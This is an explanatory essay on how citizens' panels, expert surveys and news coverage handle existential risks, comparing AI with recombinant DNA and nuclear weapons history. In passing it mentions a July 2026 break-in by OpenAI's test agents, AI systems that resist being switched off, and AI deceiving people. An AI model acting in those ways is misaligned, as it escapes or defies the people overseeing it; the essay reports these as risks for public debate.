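Several groups held forums on AI in late 2025:

| Forum | Participants | Subject |
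|---|---|---|
| National deliberation, October | 202 across the United States and 52 in Colorado | Software that helps decide who gets a job, a home or medical care |
| Industry-Wide Forum, November | 503 in the United States and India | AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf |
| Swiss citizens' assembly, November | 40 in French-speaking Switzerland | AI in general |

Stanford ran the two larger ones. The national deliberation has the stronger design because researchers also surveyed control groups of 273 people across the country and 67 in Colorado, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. Participants discussed the proposals in a Colorado law on automated decisions. Government Technology reported that the legislature had already postponed the law to June 2026, so the question they were debating was still unsettled. But people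 harmed by biased hiring software can complain, sue and get the rules changed. An existential catastrophe may leave no one able to do that, so even an excellent discussion of hiring software is only indirect evidence about how people would judge an existential risk.

AI agents are closer to the systems that worry researchers, because they act without a person approving every step. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants liked agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. During the discussions, they became open to riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring an agent to ask for approval before completing an action. The announcement gives no before-and-after percentages, so readers can't tell how many people changed their minds or by how much.

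Six companies took part in the Industry-Wide Forum, including Meta and Microsoft. An executive at Cohere, another participant, said the results underscored the importance of work the company was already doing, and a Meta executive said that technology serves people better when it reflects their feedback. Neither named anything their company would do differently. In December the Stanford lab helped hold a symposium in Washington on public attitudes to AI. Two members of Congress attended, according to the Hoover Institution, but their attendance doesn't show that they acted on what citizens said.

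The Swiss assembly was more like the Cambridge board. Organisers surveyed 734 residents, then picked 40 of those who were interested, with a mix of ages, education levels and interest in politics. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the 20 proposals they produced over two weekends. But EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, could not put the proposals into law, whereas the Cambridge council had asked for its board's advice and had to vote on the result within weeks.

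None of the three seems to have led a government or company to announce a decision. No one seems to have held a full deliberative forum in 2025 or 2026 on whether companies should build AI that might escape human control. In June 2026, researchers in Scotland called for a citizens' assembly on AI (University of Edinburgh, *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report*, 2026).

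### Are the panels too small?

It may seem absurd for 40 people to speak for a country. Suppose that 60 per cent of the population would support some safety rule if everyone had time to study it. The chance that a randomly chosen panel would have a majority against the rule is about:

- 27 per cent for a panel of nine
- 7 per cent for a panel of 40
- 0.2 per cent for a panel of 202

A panel of 40 can detect a clear majority but is too small to tell 52 per cent support from 48. For an important decision, organisers can run several panels separately and see whether they agree.

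This arithmetic depends on random selection, but people choose whether to attend. The 40 Swiss members had all said they were interested. Organisers can correct for age and education more easily than for curiosity or trust in universities.

It also assumes that members reach their conclusions independently, though they spend days influencing one another. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff et al., 2026) suggests looking at whether a discussion changes who agrees with whom or shifts everyone's views by the same amount. Suppose three people rate their support for a rule at 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. If they finish at 4, 7 and 10, everyone has moved up two points, which could be because the evidence was strong or because the briefing was slanted. If they finish at 7, 4 and 8, it is harder to blame the briefing, because they drew different conclusions from it.

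A large advantage of small panels is that organisers can inform their members properly. Marchant and Askland (2003) complained in *GM Foods* that most public consultation involved either a few people, usually from interest groups, or many people without making sure that they knew anything about the subject. They hoped that online deliberation would solve this. Stanford's forums now meet online, and software does some of the moderating, so they can be much larger than the Cambridge board. Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots had 1,545 participants in four countries, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*. That is still a tiny part of the public, and everyone else has to decide whether to trust the participants.

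### Who chooses the question?

Organisers can influence the result without saying anything false, by choosing what to ask. The Cambridge council told its board to consider whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. The board wrote that deeper philosophical issues, including whether all knowledge is worth pursuing, were beyond its scope. Park and Thacher, who belonged to a left-wing scientists' group, thought the board had therefore missed the most important questions, such as who would profit from genetic engineering and what people would use it for.

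The same thing could easily happen with AI. The companies in the Industry-Wide Forum wanted to know how people would like agents to behave. A participant who thought nobody should build more capable agents could say so, but the forum was not designed to find out how many people agreed. Outside groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked its briefing for balance, which is a safeguard against slanted answers but helps less if the question itself is too narrow.

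A better safeguard is to let members add options, call their own witnesses and reject the question if they think it is the wrong one. The Cambridge board did some of this when it made unrequested recommendations about industry and federal policy. A narrow question also has advantages. Wald regretted that the national debate had shrunk to laboratory safety, but he admitted that safety was a smaller subject and easier to handle. The council might have waited years for an answer if it had asked its board whether humans should alter the genes of living things.

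### Does the effect last?

Fishkin's group has studied whether a weekend spent learning about a subject still affects people a year after they return to their usual newspapers, friends and arguments. In 2019 it brought together more than 500 American voters to discuss national issues, and the following year they voted differently from a control group. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin describes a later experiment with a follow-up at the midterm elections, and asks whether wider use of such forums could produce more thoughtful voters. The difference in voting is a lasting effect, but it doesn't show whether people still remember the arguments.

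For a single decision this may not matter, since a jury's verdict stands even if the jurors later forget the evidence. But a technology keeps changing, and someone has to keep watching it. In 1978 Cambridge accidentally repealed its recombinant DNA rules. By the following spring so many members had left the city's oversight committee that it couldn't enforce anything. The problem came to light in 1980, when Biogen asked about opening a laboratory, and the city revived the committee and the review board to help revise the rules.

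At the hearings on Biogen, a former board member who called herself "Mrs. Average Citizen" said that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened" of a factory that would use recombinant DNA. She may have forgotten what she had learned in 1976, but that knowledge may also have given her reason to worry. The board had approved small university experiments under strict conditions, while Biogen wanted to grow altered bacteria in much larger quantities, in a neighbourhood with old wooden sewers running under it.

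### When the experts disagree

Sullivan argued that the Nobel laureates' disagreement about the danger was a reason not to let scientists decide, though it may seem strange to ask a nun and a structural engineer instead. David Clem, a Cambridge councillor, realised early on that he couldn't assess the scientific risk, so he looked at how the scientists had drawn up their safety rules. He objected that people who wanted to do the research should not also regulate it. Citizens can judge a conflict of interest like this without knowing any biology.

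Disagreement among experts can even help. Park and Thacher thought the board did well partly because it could hear scientists and technicians who opposed Harvard's view. If every expert had worked for the same side, the members would have had little basis for a judgment. But organisers who invite one expert from each side may make a 95–5 split look even, so a balanced briefing also has to include how many specialists hold each view.

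*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes a division of labour that resembles Robert Dahl's. Citizens' assemblies would decide how much risk a society should accept, set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and later review whether officials kept to those limits. Specialists would diagnose technical failures, because that takes speed and training and the details may be too dangerous to share with an assembly.

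This works well when specialists can supply a rough probability. It works less well for advanced AI, where one expert may put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent and another at 50. A panel can't tell which is right by listening to both for a weekend. It can still decide what precautions to take while the experts disagree, as the Cambridge board did when it allowed the research in weakened bacteria. Scientists then ran some of the feared experiments in a P4 laboratory, and the results were reassuring enough that regulators could relax the rules. A panel on AI could similarly let companies proceed in stages, with tests before each, but only if those tests would reveal the danger before it was too late to stop.

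## Do scholars and journalists give the public what it needs?

Members of the Cambridge review board heard 75 hours of testimony before deciding. Almost everyone else learns about dangerous technologies from journalists and the few scientists who write for the public, so informed debate depends largely on what they choose to explain. Scientists worried about nuclear weapons tried two different ways of informing the public.

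### Facts without advice

Hydrogen bomb tests in the 1950s threw radioactive strontium-90 high into the atmosphere, and rain and snow brought it down. Cows ate contaminated grass, children drank the milk, and the strontium settled in the children's bones and teeth because the body treats it like calcium. The Atomic Energy Commission was measuring strontium in bones from autopsies without asking the families, but most people had never heard of the programme, according to *Incisors in the heartland* (Mangano, 2011).

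In April 1958, scientists at Washington University joined members of local religious, women's and labour groups to form the Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information. Its founders included the biologist Barry Commoner and, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970*, Edna Gellhorn, a veteran of civic campaigns. The committee published bulletins and sent out speakers, but took no position on whether nuclear testing should continue.

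Many of the members belonged to the movement to ban the bomb, but Moore (2007) explains in *Disrupting Science* that the scientists persuaded the rest to stick to information. Taking sides was risky because security investigators were still looking for disloyal scientists. The founders had also tried to get colleagues to take a common stand on political questions and found that few could agree on one.

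Commoner also had a principled reason. He thought scientists could find out how much strontium-90 a child absorbed but had no special authority to say how much was acceptable. In 1966 he called the belief that they had such authority "profoundly destructive of the democratic process", as the historian Michael Egan recounts in Policy Options. Robert Dahl made much the same argument about nuclear strategy in 1985.

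The committee's best-known project began in December 1958, after a biochemist proposed in *Nature* that scientists test children's milk teeth for strontium-90. Volunteers handed out forms through schools, libraries and drugstores, and children who sent in a tooth got a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The Committee for Nuclear Information's booklet *Baby Tooth Survey* reports that 10,000 teeth arrived in one month in 1960. By 1970 the total was over 300,000. The results suggested that St Louis children born in 1963 had, on average, 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950.

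That figure showed parents that fallout was reaching their children, but not how much harm it was doing. Fifty times a very small dose may still be a small dose, and the university's researchers did not use the teeth to estimate cancer risk. The figure also did not help anyone compare policies, but a later estimate was more useful for that. According to Missouri Encyclopedia, the supervisor of the tooth laboratory calculated that strontium-90 absorption in one-year-olds would have risen a hundredfold if testing had continued at the 1962 rate until the end of 1965.

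The committee was less neutral than its rule suggests. According to The Nation's *Remembering Barry Commoner*, Commoner had advised Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, who then called for an end to nuclear tests. Eric Reiss, a physician at the university, presented the tooth results to the Senate when he testified for the 1963 test-ban treaty. The decision to collect babies' teeth was itself likely to worry parents. But the measurements held up, and researchers in several European countries also found that strontium-90 rose sharply during the tests and fell after the treaty. The main strength of the committee's approach is that people can check a measurement without sharing the politics of whoever made it.

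### Carl Sagan's campaign

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who had presented the television series *Cosmos*, did tell people what to conclude. On 30 October 1983 he warned in *Parade*, a Sunday supplement that reached more than 10 million Americans, that a nuclear war could freeze the planet. The argument had five steps:

1. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire.
2. Burning buildings, fuel and plastics produce huge amounts of black soot.
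3. The heat carries much of the soot above the clouds, where rain cannot wash it out.
4. The soot absorbs sunlight, which warms it and lifts it higher, so it stays up for months or years.
5. The ground below gets dark and cold, and crops fail around the world.

Sagan and four colleagues had described the calculations in a technical paper, but the journal *Science* did not publish it until 23 December. For nearly eight weeks, other scientists could read the warning in a magazine but not check the work behind it. A critic at the Independent Institute complained that Sagan had scooped his own paper.

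The launch of the nuclear winter findings was a publicity campaign. Organisers of a conference on the subject had hired a public relations agency in April, according to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985). Fellman's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* recounts that at the conference, held the day after the article appeared, Sagan told scientists and reporters he wished his findings were "only a ghost story". But about a hundred scientists had already examined the findings at a closed meeting in Massachusetts that spring, and *Science* had accepted the paper.

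In *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) also argued for smaller nuclear arsenals. He pointed out that the world had fewer than 3,000 cities with 100,000 people or more, and concluded that the superpowers had far more weapons than they needed to deter each other. Readers got the climate science and the policy argument together, from the same trusted person, and might easily have thought that accepting the first meant accepting the second.

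Sagan's fame did help the research, and his campaign brought a new and very technical idea to the attention of the American and Soviet governments within months. According to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, three of his co-authors worked at a NASA laboratory whose director was afraid of annoying the Reagan administration. Sagan persuaded him to drop his objections. In 1984 Sagan debated nuclear winter before Congress with Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb. The Pentagon accepted that nuclear winter might happen but saw no reason to change its strategy. Soviet scientists took up the theory, and in 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev mentioned Sagan's influence to Reagan.

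Many people judged nuclear winter by what they thought of Sagan, who in public focused on the most extreme predictions. Teller, who also tended to pick the most frightening figures when he discussed Soviet strength, did not deny that the Earth might cool. He said, correctly, that nobody knew enough to be sure.

### From winter to autumn

Sagan's group had used a simple model that treated the atmosphere as a single column of air above dry land. It had no oceans to keep the land warm and no winds to spread the smoke unevenly. In many of their scenarios, land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25°C. (Smithsonian magazine reports this as a drop of 15 to 25 degrees, which would be a good deal milder.)

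In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published a reappraisal of nuclear winter in *Foreign Affairs*. Their three-dimensional model, which included the oceans and let rain remove some of the smoke, produced much less cooling than the original theory had predicted. They judged the probability of the global apocalypse in that theory to be "vanishingly low". Others began to call the milder effect "nuclear autumn". But Thompson and Schneider still thought the damage to farming could cause mass starvation, including in countries that no bomb had hit.

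Many people remembered only that scientists had debunked nuclear winter. Sagan's campaign was partly to blame, because it had made the coldest scenario the one he had to defend. If he had told *Parade* readers that the cooling might be anything from moderate to catastrophic, and the third step was the least certain, the 1986 results would have looked like ordinary progress.

In 1991, retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Carl Sagan had warned that smoke from such fires might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of Asia. The sky over the Persian Gulf turned black at noon and temperatures there fell by several degrees, but most of the smoke stayed low and Asia's harvests were spared. Sagan later included the prediction in a published list of his own mistakes. Burning oil wells differ from burning cities, so the fires did not disprove nuclear winter,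 but they did show that he had been too confident about how high smoke would rise.

Scientists still disagree about how much a nuclear war would cool the climate. Since 2007, researchers at universities and civilian agencies have used modern climate models to study smaller nuclear wars, and have mostly found severe cooling. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia. Researchers at the American laboratories that design nuclear weapons have found much less cooling, because less soot reaches the upper atmosphere in their simulations. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that scientists split along the same lines in the 1980s. He suspects that the weapons laboratories have an interest in finding less cooling, since nuclear weapons are less useful to a country that would starve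 itself by attacking with them.

That is a reason to examine the laboratories' work closely, but scientists who favour disarmament have an interest too. Martin (1988) had already argued in *Nuclear winter* that politics seemed to have influenced both the assumptions in the models and the criticisms of them. Knowing who funds the scientists cannot settle physical questions such as how high smoke rises.

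Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The review traces the steps from explosion to famine and lists what researchers don't know about each. For example, modern cities may burn differently from those of the 1940s, and nobody is sure how quickly rain would remove the soot. The uncertainty grows with each step. Members of the review committee urged researchers to spend less time on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

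The committee described four possible wars, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and one warheads, but did not estimate how any of them would affect the climate. This approach is scrupulous and gives scientists a good list of things to study. But a voter cannot learn from the committee's summary whether a war with 150 warheads would probably cause a worldwide famine.

Researchers are still producing new results. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) reports on simulations in which a relatively small war in the tropics damaged the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia. Brian Toon, one of Sagan's original co-authors, was due to lecture at Stanford in October 2026. The notice for his talk, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), begins with the range of estimates for deaths in a nuclear war, from none to everyone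 on Earth. A United Nations panel is due to publish a study in 2027, the UN's first on the subject since 1988.

### Why an average misinforms

Experts on nuclear winter at least agree on what they would need to measure. Experts on AI are arguing about machines that nobody has built yet, and people often reduce the argument to a single number.

The most famous number comes from a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues carried out in 2023. They asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how likely it was that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. Models have improved so much since then that these figures are now mostly of historical interest, but the gap between them is still instructive. Ten imaginary researchers could produce both figures by giving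 these answers:

0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 10, 15, 40, 80

The ten estimates in this group have a mean of 16.2 per cent, but none of them is close to that figure. Eight are lower, and one person thinks disaster is more likely than not. The mean would be the same if all ten people had answered 16.2, so it doesn't show the public that they disagree.

The answers also depended on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked a different random group of researchers in the same survey about the narrower danger that humans would cause the same outcome by failing to control advanced AI. The median estimate was 10 per cent. A narrow danger can't be more likely than a broad one that includes it, so at least some of these estimates were not worked out very carefully. Optimists gave worrying estimates too. About two thirds of the researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones,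 and nearly half of this group still put the chance of something as bad as extinction at 5 per cent or more.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using a more careful method, the Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds and covered 24 risks from AI, with each expert giving probabilities only for the risks they knew about. The experts thought that 18 of the 24 had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. The highest figure, 21.5 per cent, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or deceiving people.

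"Catastrophe" here did not mean extinction. It meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion. Other well-known estimates concern quite different events:

| Who gave the estimate | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or a similar loss of human power | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
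| AI specialists, 2022 forecasting tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, same tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Saeri and colleagues' experts | Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, 2026 | AI kills everyone | Within ten years | Over 10% |

Superforecasters have a good record of predicting events over the next year or two, which may or may not help them predict events decades away. Even Saeri and colleagues give only one extinction figure from that tournament. They write that its forecasters put the risk at about 3 per cent, but that was the specialists' estimate, about eight times the superforecasters'.

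Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their experts had volunteered, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. They give a range of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent around the average of 21.5. This range shows how precisely they know the average, though a reader could easily mistake it for the spread of expert opinion. Individual experts differed sharply on how likely the worst outcomes were. They agreed much more about who was most exposed to the risks (mainly users and the general public) and who was most responsible for dealing with them (mainly AI developers and governments).

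For voters, the study's biggest gap is that it did not compare remedies. When the experts assumed that companies and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe caused by companies or countries racing one another fell from about 17 to 7 per cent. But nobody specified what those efforts were. One expert may have imagined strict licensing and another better testing, so voters can't tell from the estimates which to support.

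Longer discussion does not necessarily bring experts closer to agreement. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to discuss their differences for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. None of the events before 2030 that they considered seemed likely to narrow the gap much. Averaging the two groups' estimates would have hidden the most useful finding, that well-informed people can hear each other out and still differ by a factor of more than 100.

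Counting signatures on an open letter is no better a guide to expert opinion than averaging experts' probability estimates. More than 50,000 people signed the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, contacted 143 of the early signatories and heard from 37. Hardly any of the 37 had expected a pause, and most did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". The respondents had signed to get the attention of companies, regulators or the public. Those who didn't reply may have had other views, but a newspaper that counted every signature as agreement with the letter's argument would have been wrong about most of the 37.

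### Reports on a divided field

A committee can describe a disagreement without reducing it to a single estimate. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026, is the most ambitious attempt to do this for AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, leads a group of more than 100 experts, and over 30 countries have nominated people to advise them. The group explains that some experts find it implausible that humans will lose control of AI, while others think it likely. Instead of giving a single probability, they describe the abilities a system would need for this to happen and the evidence on whether current systems have them.

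Like the St Louis committee, they leave the choice of policy to others. But they describe an "evidence dilemma", much like Collingridge's, in which governments have to choose between acting on weak evidence and perhaps acting too late.

A large group of authors cannot easily keep up with AI. Anyone relying on the February edition would have missed the break-in by OpenAI's test agents that July, which bears directly on the question of control. Bengio's group has sometimes published shorter updates between editions for this reason. A bigger problem is that the report is written for officials. Few voters will read it, so most of what the public learns from it will come through journalists.

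The United Nations has set up a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. The panel is supposed to produce a yearly "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary for governments to discuss at meetings, the first of which was planned for Geneva that July. Its members come from many more countries than the few where companies build the most advanced models, which partly answers Cremer and Kemp's complaint about who decides which dangers matter. That range could also make agreement harder, and the summaries may say very little if the members have to agree on every sentence.

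A panel can be "non-prescriptive" and still discuss the options. It could set out what licensing, legal liability and a limit on computing power would each cost, and what evidence there is that each would work, without recommending any of them. This would help the public more than another estimate of the danger.

### What the news covers

British news coverage of AI in 2018 relied heavily on companies that were selling it. That year the Reuters Institute at Oxford studied 760 articles from six British news outlets. Nearly 60 per cent were about companies' products, announcements or projects, and 12 per cent mentioned Elon Musk. A third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government.

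ChatGPT changed news coverage of AI. Igor Ryazanov and colleagues analysed 5,846 articles that popular English-language news sites published in the six months before and the six months after its release in November 2022. Attention to AI rose tenfold after the release. Experts and political leaders became more prominent, and journalists linked AI with danger more often. The dangers included extinction, since the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement came out in those later months. Journalists had noticed the warnings, but the increase doesn't show whether they explained them to readers.

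Many scholars think the public isn't getting what it needs from scholars and journalists. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics who study AI and its future. The interviewees complained that stories about AI present it as either a miracle cure or a killer robot, and leave out the ordinary uses that most people will encounter. They blamed the media, science fiction and technology companies. The interviews are good evidence of what academics think of the coverage, but the study did not examine the coverage itself.

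Nobody seems to have published a count of how often articles about human extinction, whether from AI, nuclear war or engineered viruses, explain what governments could do about it. It would be easy to take a few hundred articles and record whether each one names a policy, gives an argument against it and quotes anyone who prefers a different one. Without such a count, nobody can say with much confidence whether the news prepares people to debate these risks or only worries them.

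### False balance and bare alarm

False balance means giving two sides equal space when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one of them. In 1984 a few physicists and astronomers who supported Reagan's plan for missile defence founded the George C. Marshall Institute. According to Smithsonian magazine, much of their work was pressing news organisations to "balance" critical stories about the plan with favourable ones. By 1986, 6,500 scientists had pledged to oppose the plan, many because they doubted that it would work, but a story that quoted one expert on each side would not have shown this.

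The institute later used the same tactic on climate change. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied a sample of 636 articles on global warming that leading American newspapers had published between 1988 and 2002. A little over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that the warming was entirely natural, although climate scientists had largely accepted the first view by the mid-1990s. The reporters were following a normal rule of fairness, but it made their readers less well informed.

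The same rule is less misleading for AI, because the experts are divided. One guest who puts the risk of extinction at 20 per cent and another who puts it at 0.1 per cent would fairly represent the two groups that argued for eight weeks in 2023. But viewers might conclude that every expert belongs to one of those groups.

The opposite fault is to report something frightening without the information people need to judge it. In November 1956 *Newsweek* reported that hydrogen bomb tests might already have released enough strontium-90 "to doom countless of the world's children to inescapable and incurable cancer". The magazine was right that fallout was dangerous, but "countless" could mean a thousand or a hundred million. In 2002 a federal study estimated that fallout would cause about 15,000 cancer deaths in the United States, as Mangano notes. That is a terrible death toll from weapons tests,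 but in the 1950s cancer killed about a quarter of a million Americans every year. Someone who knew both numbers could still have wanted the tests to stop, and would have understood much better what stopping them would achieve.

Headlines have not improved much. In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* compared 17 threats to human health. Its 37 experts estimated how many years of healthy life each would take away between 2025 and 2100. Nuclear war and the malicious use of AI ranked above all the others, including pandemics and tobacco. Benton (2026) covered the results under the headline *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*. A danger can rank high on such a list because it is fairly likely to hurt a lot of people, or because it has a tiny chance of killing everyone. These call for different responses, and the headline does not help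 readers tell which is meant.

Millions of people saw Hubinger's estimate on social media with little or no explanation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explained that inside an AI company, 10 per cent can mean that nobody has much idea, whereas an airline passenger who heard the same figure would get off the plane. It also described how a catastrophe might happen, from engineered viruses to systems that resist being switched off. But it listed Hubinger's estimate alongside one from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly". Amodei's phrase could cover many outcomes that people would survive, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

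Reporters covering AI face a further problem that climate reporters did not. AI companies work with new models weeks before anyone else sees them and have early data on later ones, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out. Oppenheimer made a similar complaint about atomic secrets in 1953. A journalist today can report what an AI company employee fears and find an outside expert who disagrees, but the journalist and the expert may never have seen the system that frightened the employee.

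## Does public concern change what governments and companies do?

A frightening news story can alarm millions of people without changing what anyone does about the danger. For public concern to reduce a risk, four things usually have to happen. People have to believe the danger is real and give it priority over most other problems. They then have to put pressure on those in power, for instance by voting against them, marching, suing or refusing to work for them. Finally, those in power have to give in and make a decision that reduces the danger.

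Public concern can fail to change policy at several points. Someone may believe that an engineered virus could kill everyone and still vote based on petrol prices. People who do care about the issue may have nobody to vote for if they think both parties are equally bad on it. And a government under pressure may do something cheap and visible that doesn't reduce the danger.

Politicians also sometimes act before voters care much about an issue. The political scientist V. O. Key argued in 1961 that they pay attention to "latent opinion", meaning what voters might think by the next election. A senator may vote to regulate AI when hardly any voters consider it a priority, because she doesn't want to explain after a disaster why she voted against regulation.

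American policy tends to follow public opinion. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro studied several hundred shifts in opinion between 1935 and 1979, and found that when policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two thirds of the time. But in 2014 Martin Gilens and Page compared almost 1,800 policy questions and found that what average citizens wanted made almost no difference to policy once they controlled for what rich people and organised interest groups wanted. Other researchers have pointed out that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate.

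It is hard to tell whether public concern changes policy on dangerous technologies, because an accident can frighten voters and officials at the same time. If a law follows, public concern may get the credit for something officials would have done anyway. Private records help because they show what leaders worried about when they weren't speaking to voters. Historians have many of these records for nuclear weapons but almost none yet for AI.

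### Fallout and the test ban

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended their nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Campaigners had been demanding an end to testing for nine years.

Campaigners against nuclear testing had an unusually good issue for winning public support. In March 1954 fallout from the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test made all 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill, and one of them died that September. More than 30 million Japanese signed petitions against hydrogen bombs. American parents could picture strontium-90 from fallout in their children's milk, and volunteers collected baby teeth to measure how much children had absorbed. Parents could also see that fallout would stop accumulating if the tests stopped. In a 1957 Gallup poll, 63 per cent of Americans said their country should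 stop testing hydrogen bombs if every other country did.

Campaigners then pressed governments to stop nuclear testing. The chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. In November 1961 a new group, Women Strike for Peace, held demonstrations in about 60 cities and claimed that 50,000 women had taken part.

Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against nuclear weapons, thinks public pressure worked, and some of his best evidence comes from inside the government. When advisers objected to Eisenhower's plan to suspend American nuclear tests in 1958, he told them that world opinion was in some ways more powerful than even hydrogen bombs in forcing American policy. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, later mainly credited Linus Pauling and the peace groups with moving Kennedy towards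 the test ban treaty, rather than the government's arms control specialists. Wiesner was one of those specialists, so he had no obvious reason to flatter the protesters.

Public concern has a harder time explaining the timing of the 1963 test ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Days later, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a ban on atmospheric tests alone, which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, turned down. Kennedy resumed atmospheric tests in April 1962 despite the protests. Khrushchev then accepted much the same offer in 1963. He did not have to answer to American protesters, but by then he had been through the Cuban missile crisis and had quarrelled openly with China, which was building its own bomb. Kennedy was also worried about China, and about nuclear weapons spreading to 15 or 20 other countries.

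The terms of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty could be explained equally well by public fear of fallout or by the limits of detection. The treaty banned the tests that spread fallout, and it banned only tests that each side could detect from a distance. Talks on a complete ban had stalled because the American and Soviet governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow for underground tests. Vannevar Bush had made the point about detection from a distance in 1952, when few Americans had heard of fallout.

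Kennedy also helped build public support for the treaty, as well as responding to it. According to Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who campaigned for the treaty, Kennedy said that summer that letters to Congress were about 15 to 1 against it. Kennedy helped Cousins and others organise a campaign of advertisements and endorsements, and by September polls put support at around 80 per cent. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. People who write to Congress are not a random sample, so the letters don't prove that most Americans were opposed, but some of the public support came after the decision to sign.

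Public concern about fallout probably did more to keep Western leaders offering a nuclear test ban than to bring about the 1963 treaty, and it faded after they signed. Testing moved underground, and the United States carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it. Kennedy had promised the military a vigorous underground programme to win its support. Parents had mostly wanted to get radioactive strontium out of milk, and the treaty achieved that. Far fewer people marched against nuclear missiles, although missiles could kill many more children than fallout from tests.

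### The nuclear freeze

The next big movement did try to stop the arms race itself. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to check on the other. The idea was easy to understand, and by the time ABC broadcast *The Day After*, more than three quarters of Americans supported it.

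On 12 June 1982, roughly a million people protested against the nuclear arms race in New York's Central Park, in one of the largest demonstrations in American history. That November, voters approved a nuclear freeze proposal in eight of the nine states where it was on the ballot. The House of Representatives had narrowly rejected a freeze resolution in August, by 204 votes to 202, but passed one in May 1983 by 278 to 149.

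Public support for a freeze had little effect on the weapons themselves. The House resolution was not binding, and later the same month the House voted to release money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Senate rejected the freeze in October. In 1984 Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, lost 49 states to Reagan, who opposed it. Many people who told pollsters they wanted a freeze evidently cared more about the economy, or trusted Reagan to negotiate a better deal. Support also dropped sharply when pollsters mentioned that the Soviet Union might cheat.

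There is still a good case that the protests changed what Reagan did. Robert McFarlane, one of his national security advisers, later said that the White House had seen the nuclear freeze movement as a serious threat to congressional support for its weapons programmes and to Reagan's re-election. Reagan began saying in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and talks on long-range weapons opened that June. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf compared several periods of protest and concluded in 1998 that protest had helped get American governments to negotiate.

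In autumn 1981, hundreds of thousands of people marched in European capitals against new American missiles. That November, Reagan offered to cancel the missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Some of his officials liked the offer because it would please the public and they were sure Moscow would refuse. Moscow did refuse for years, but once the Soviet Union had a leader willing to accept the offer, it became the basis of the 1987 treaty that scrapped both sides' missiles.

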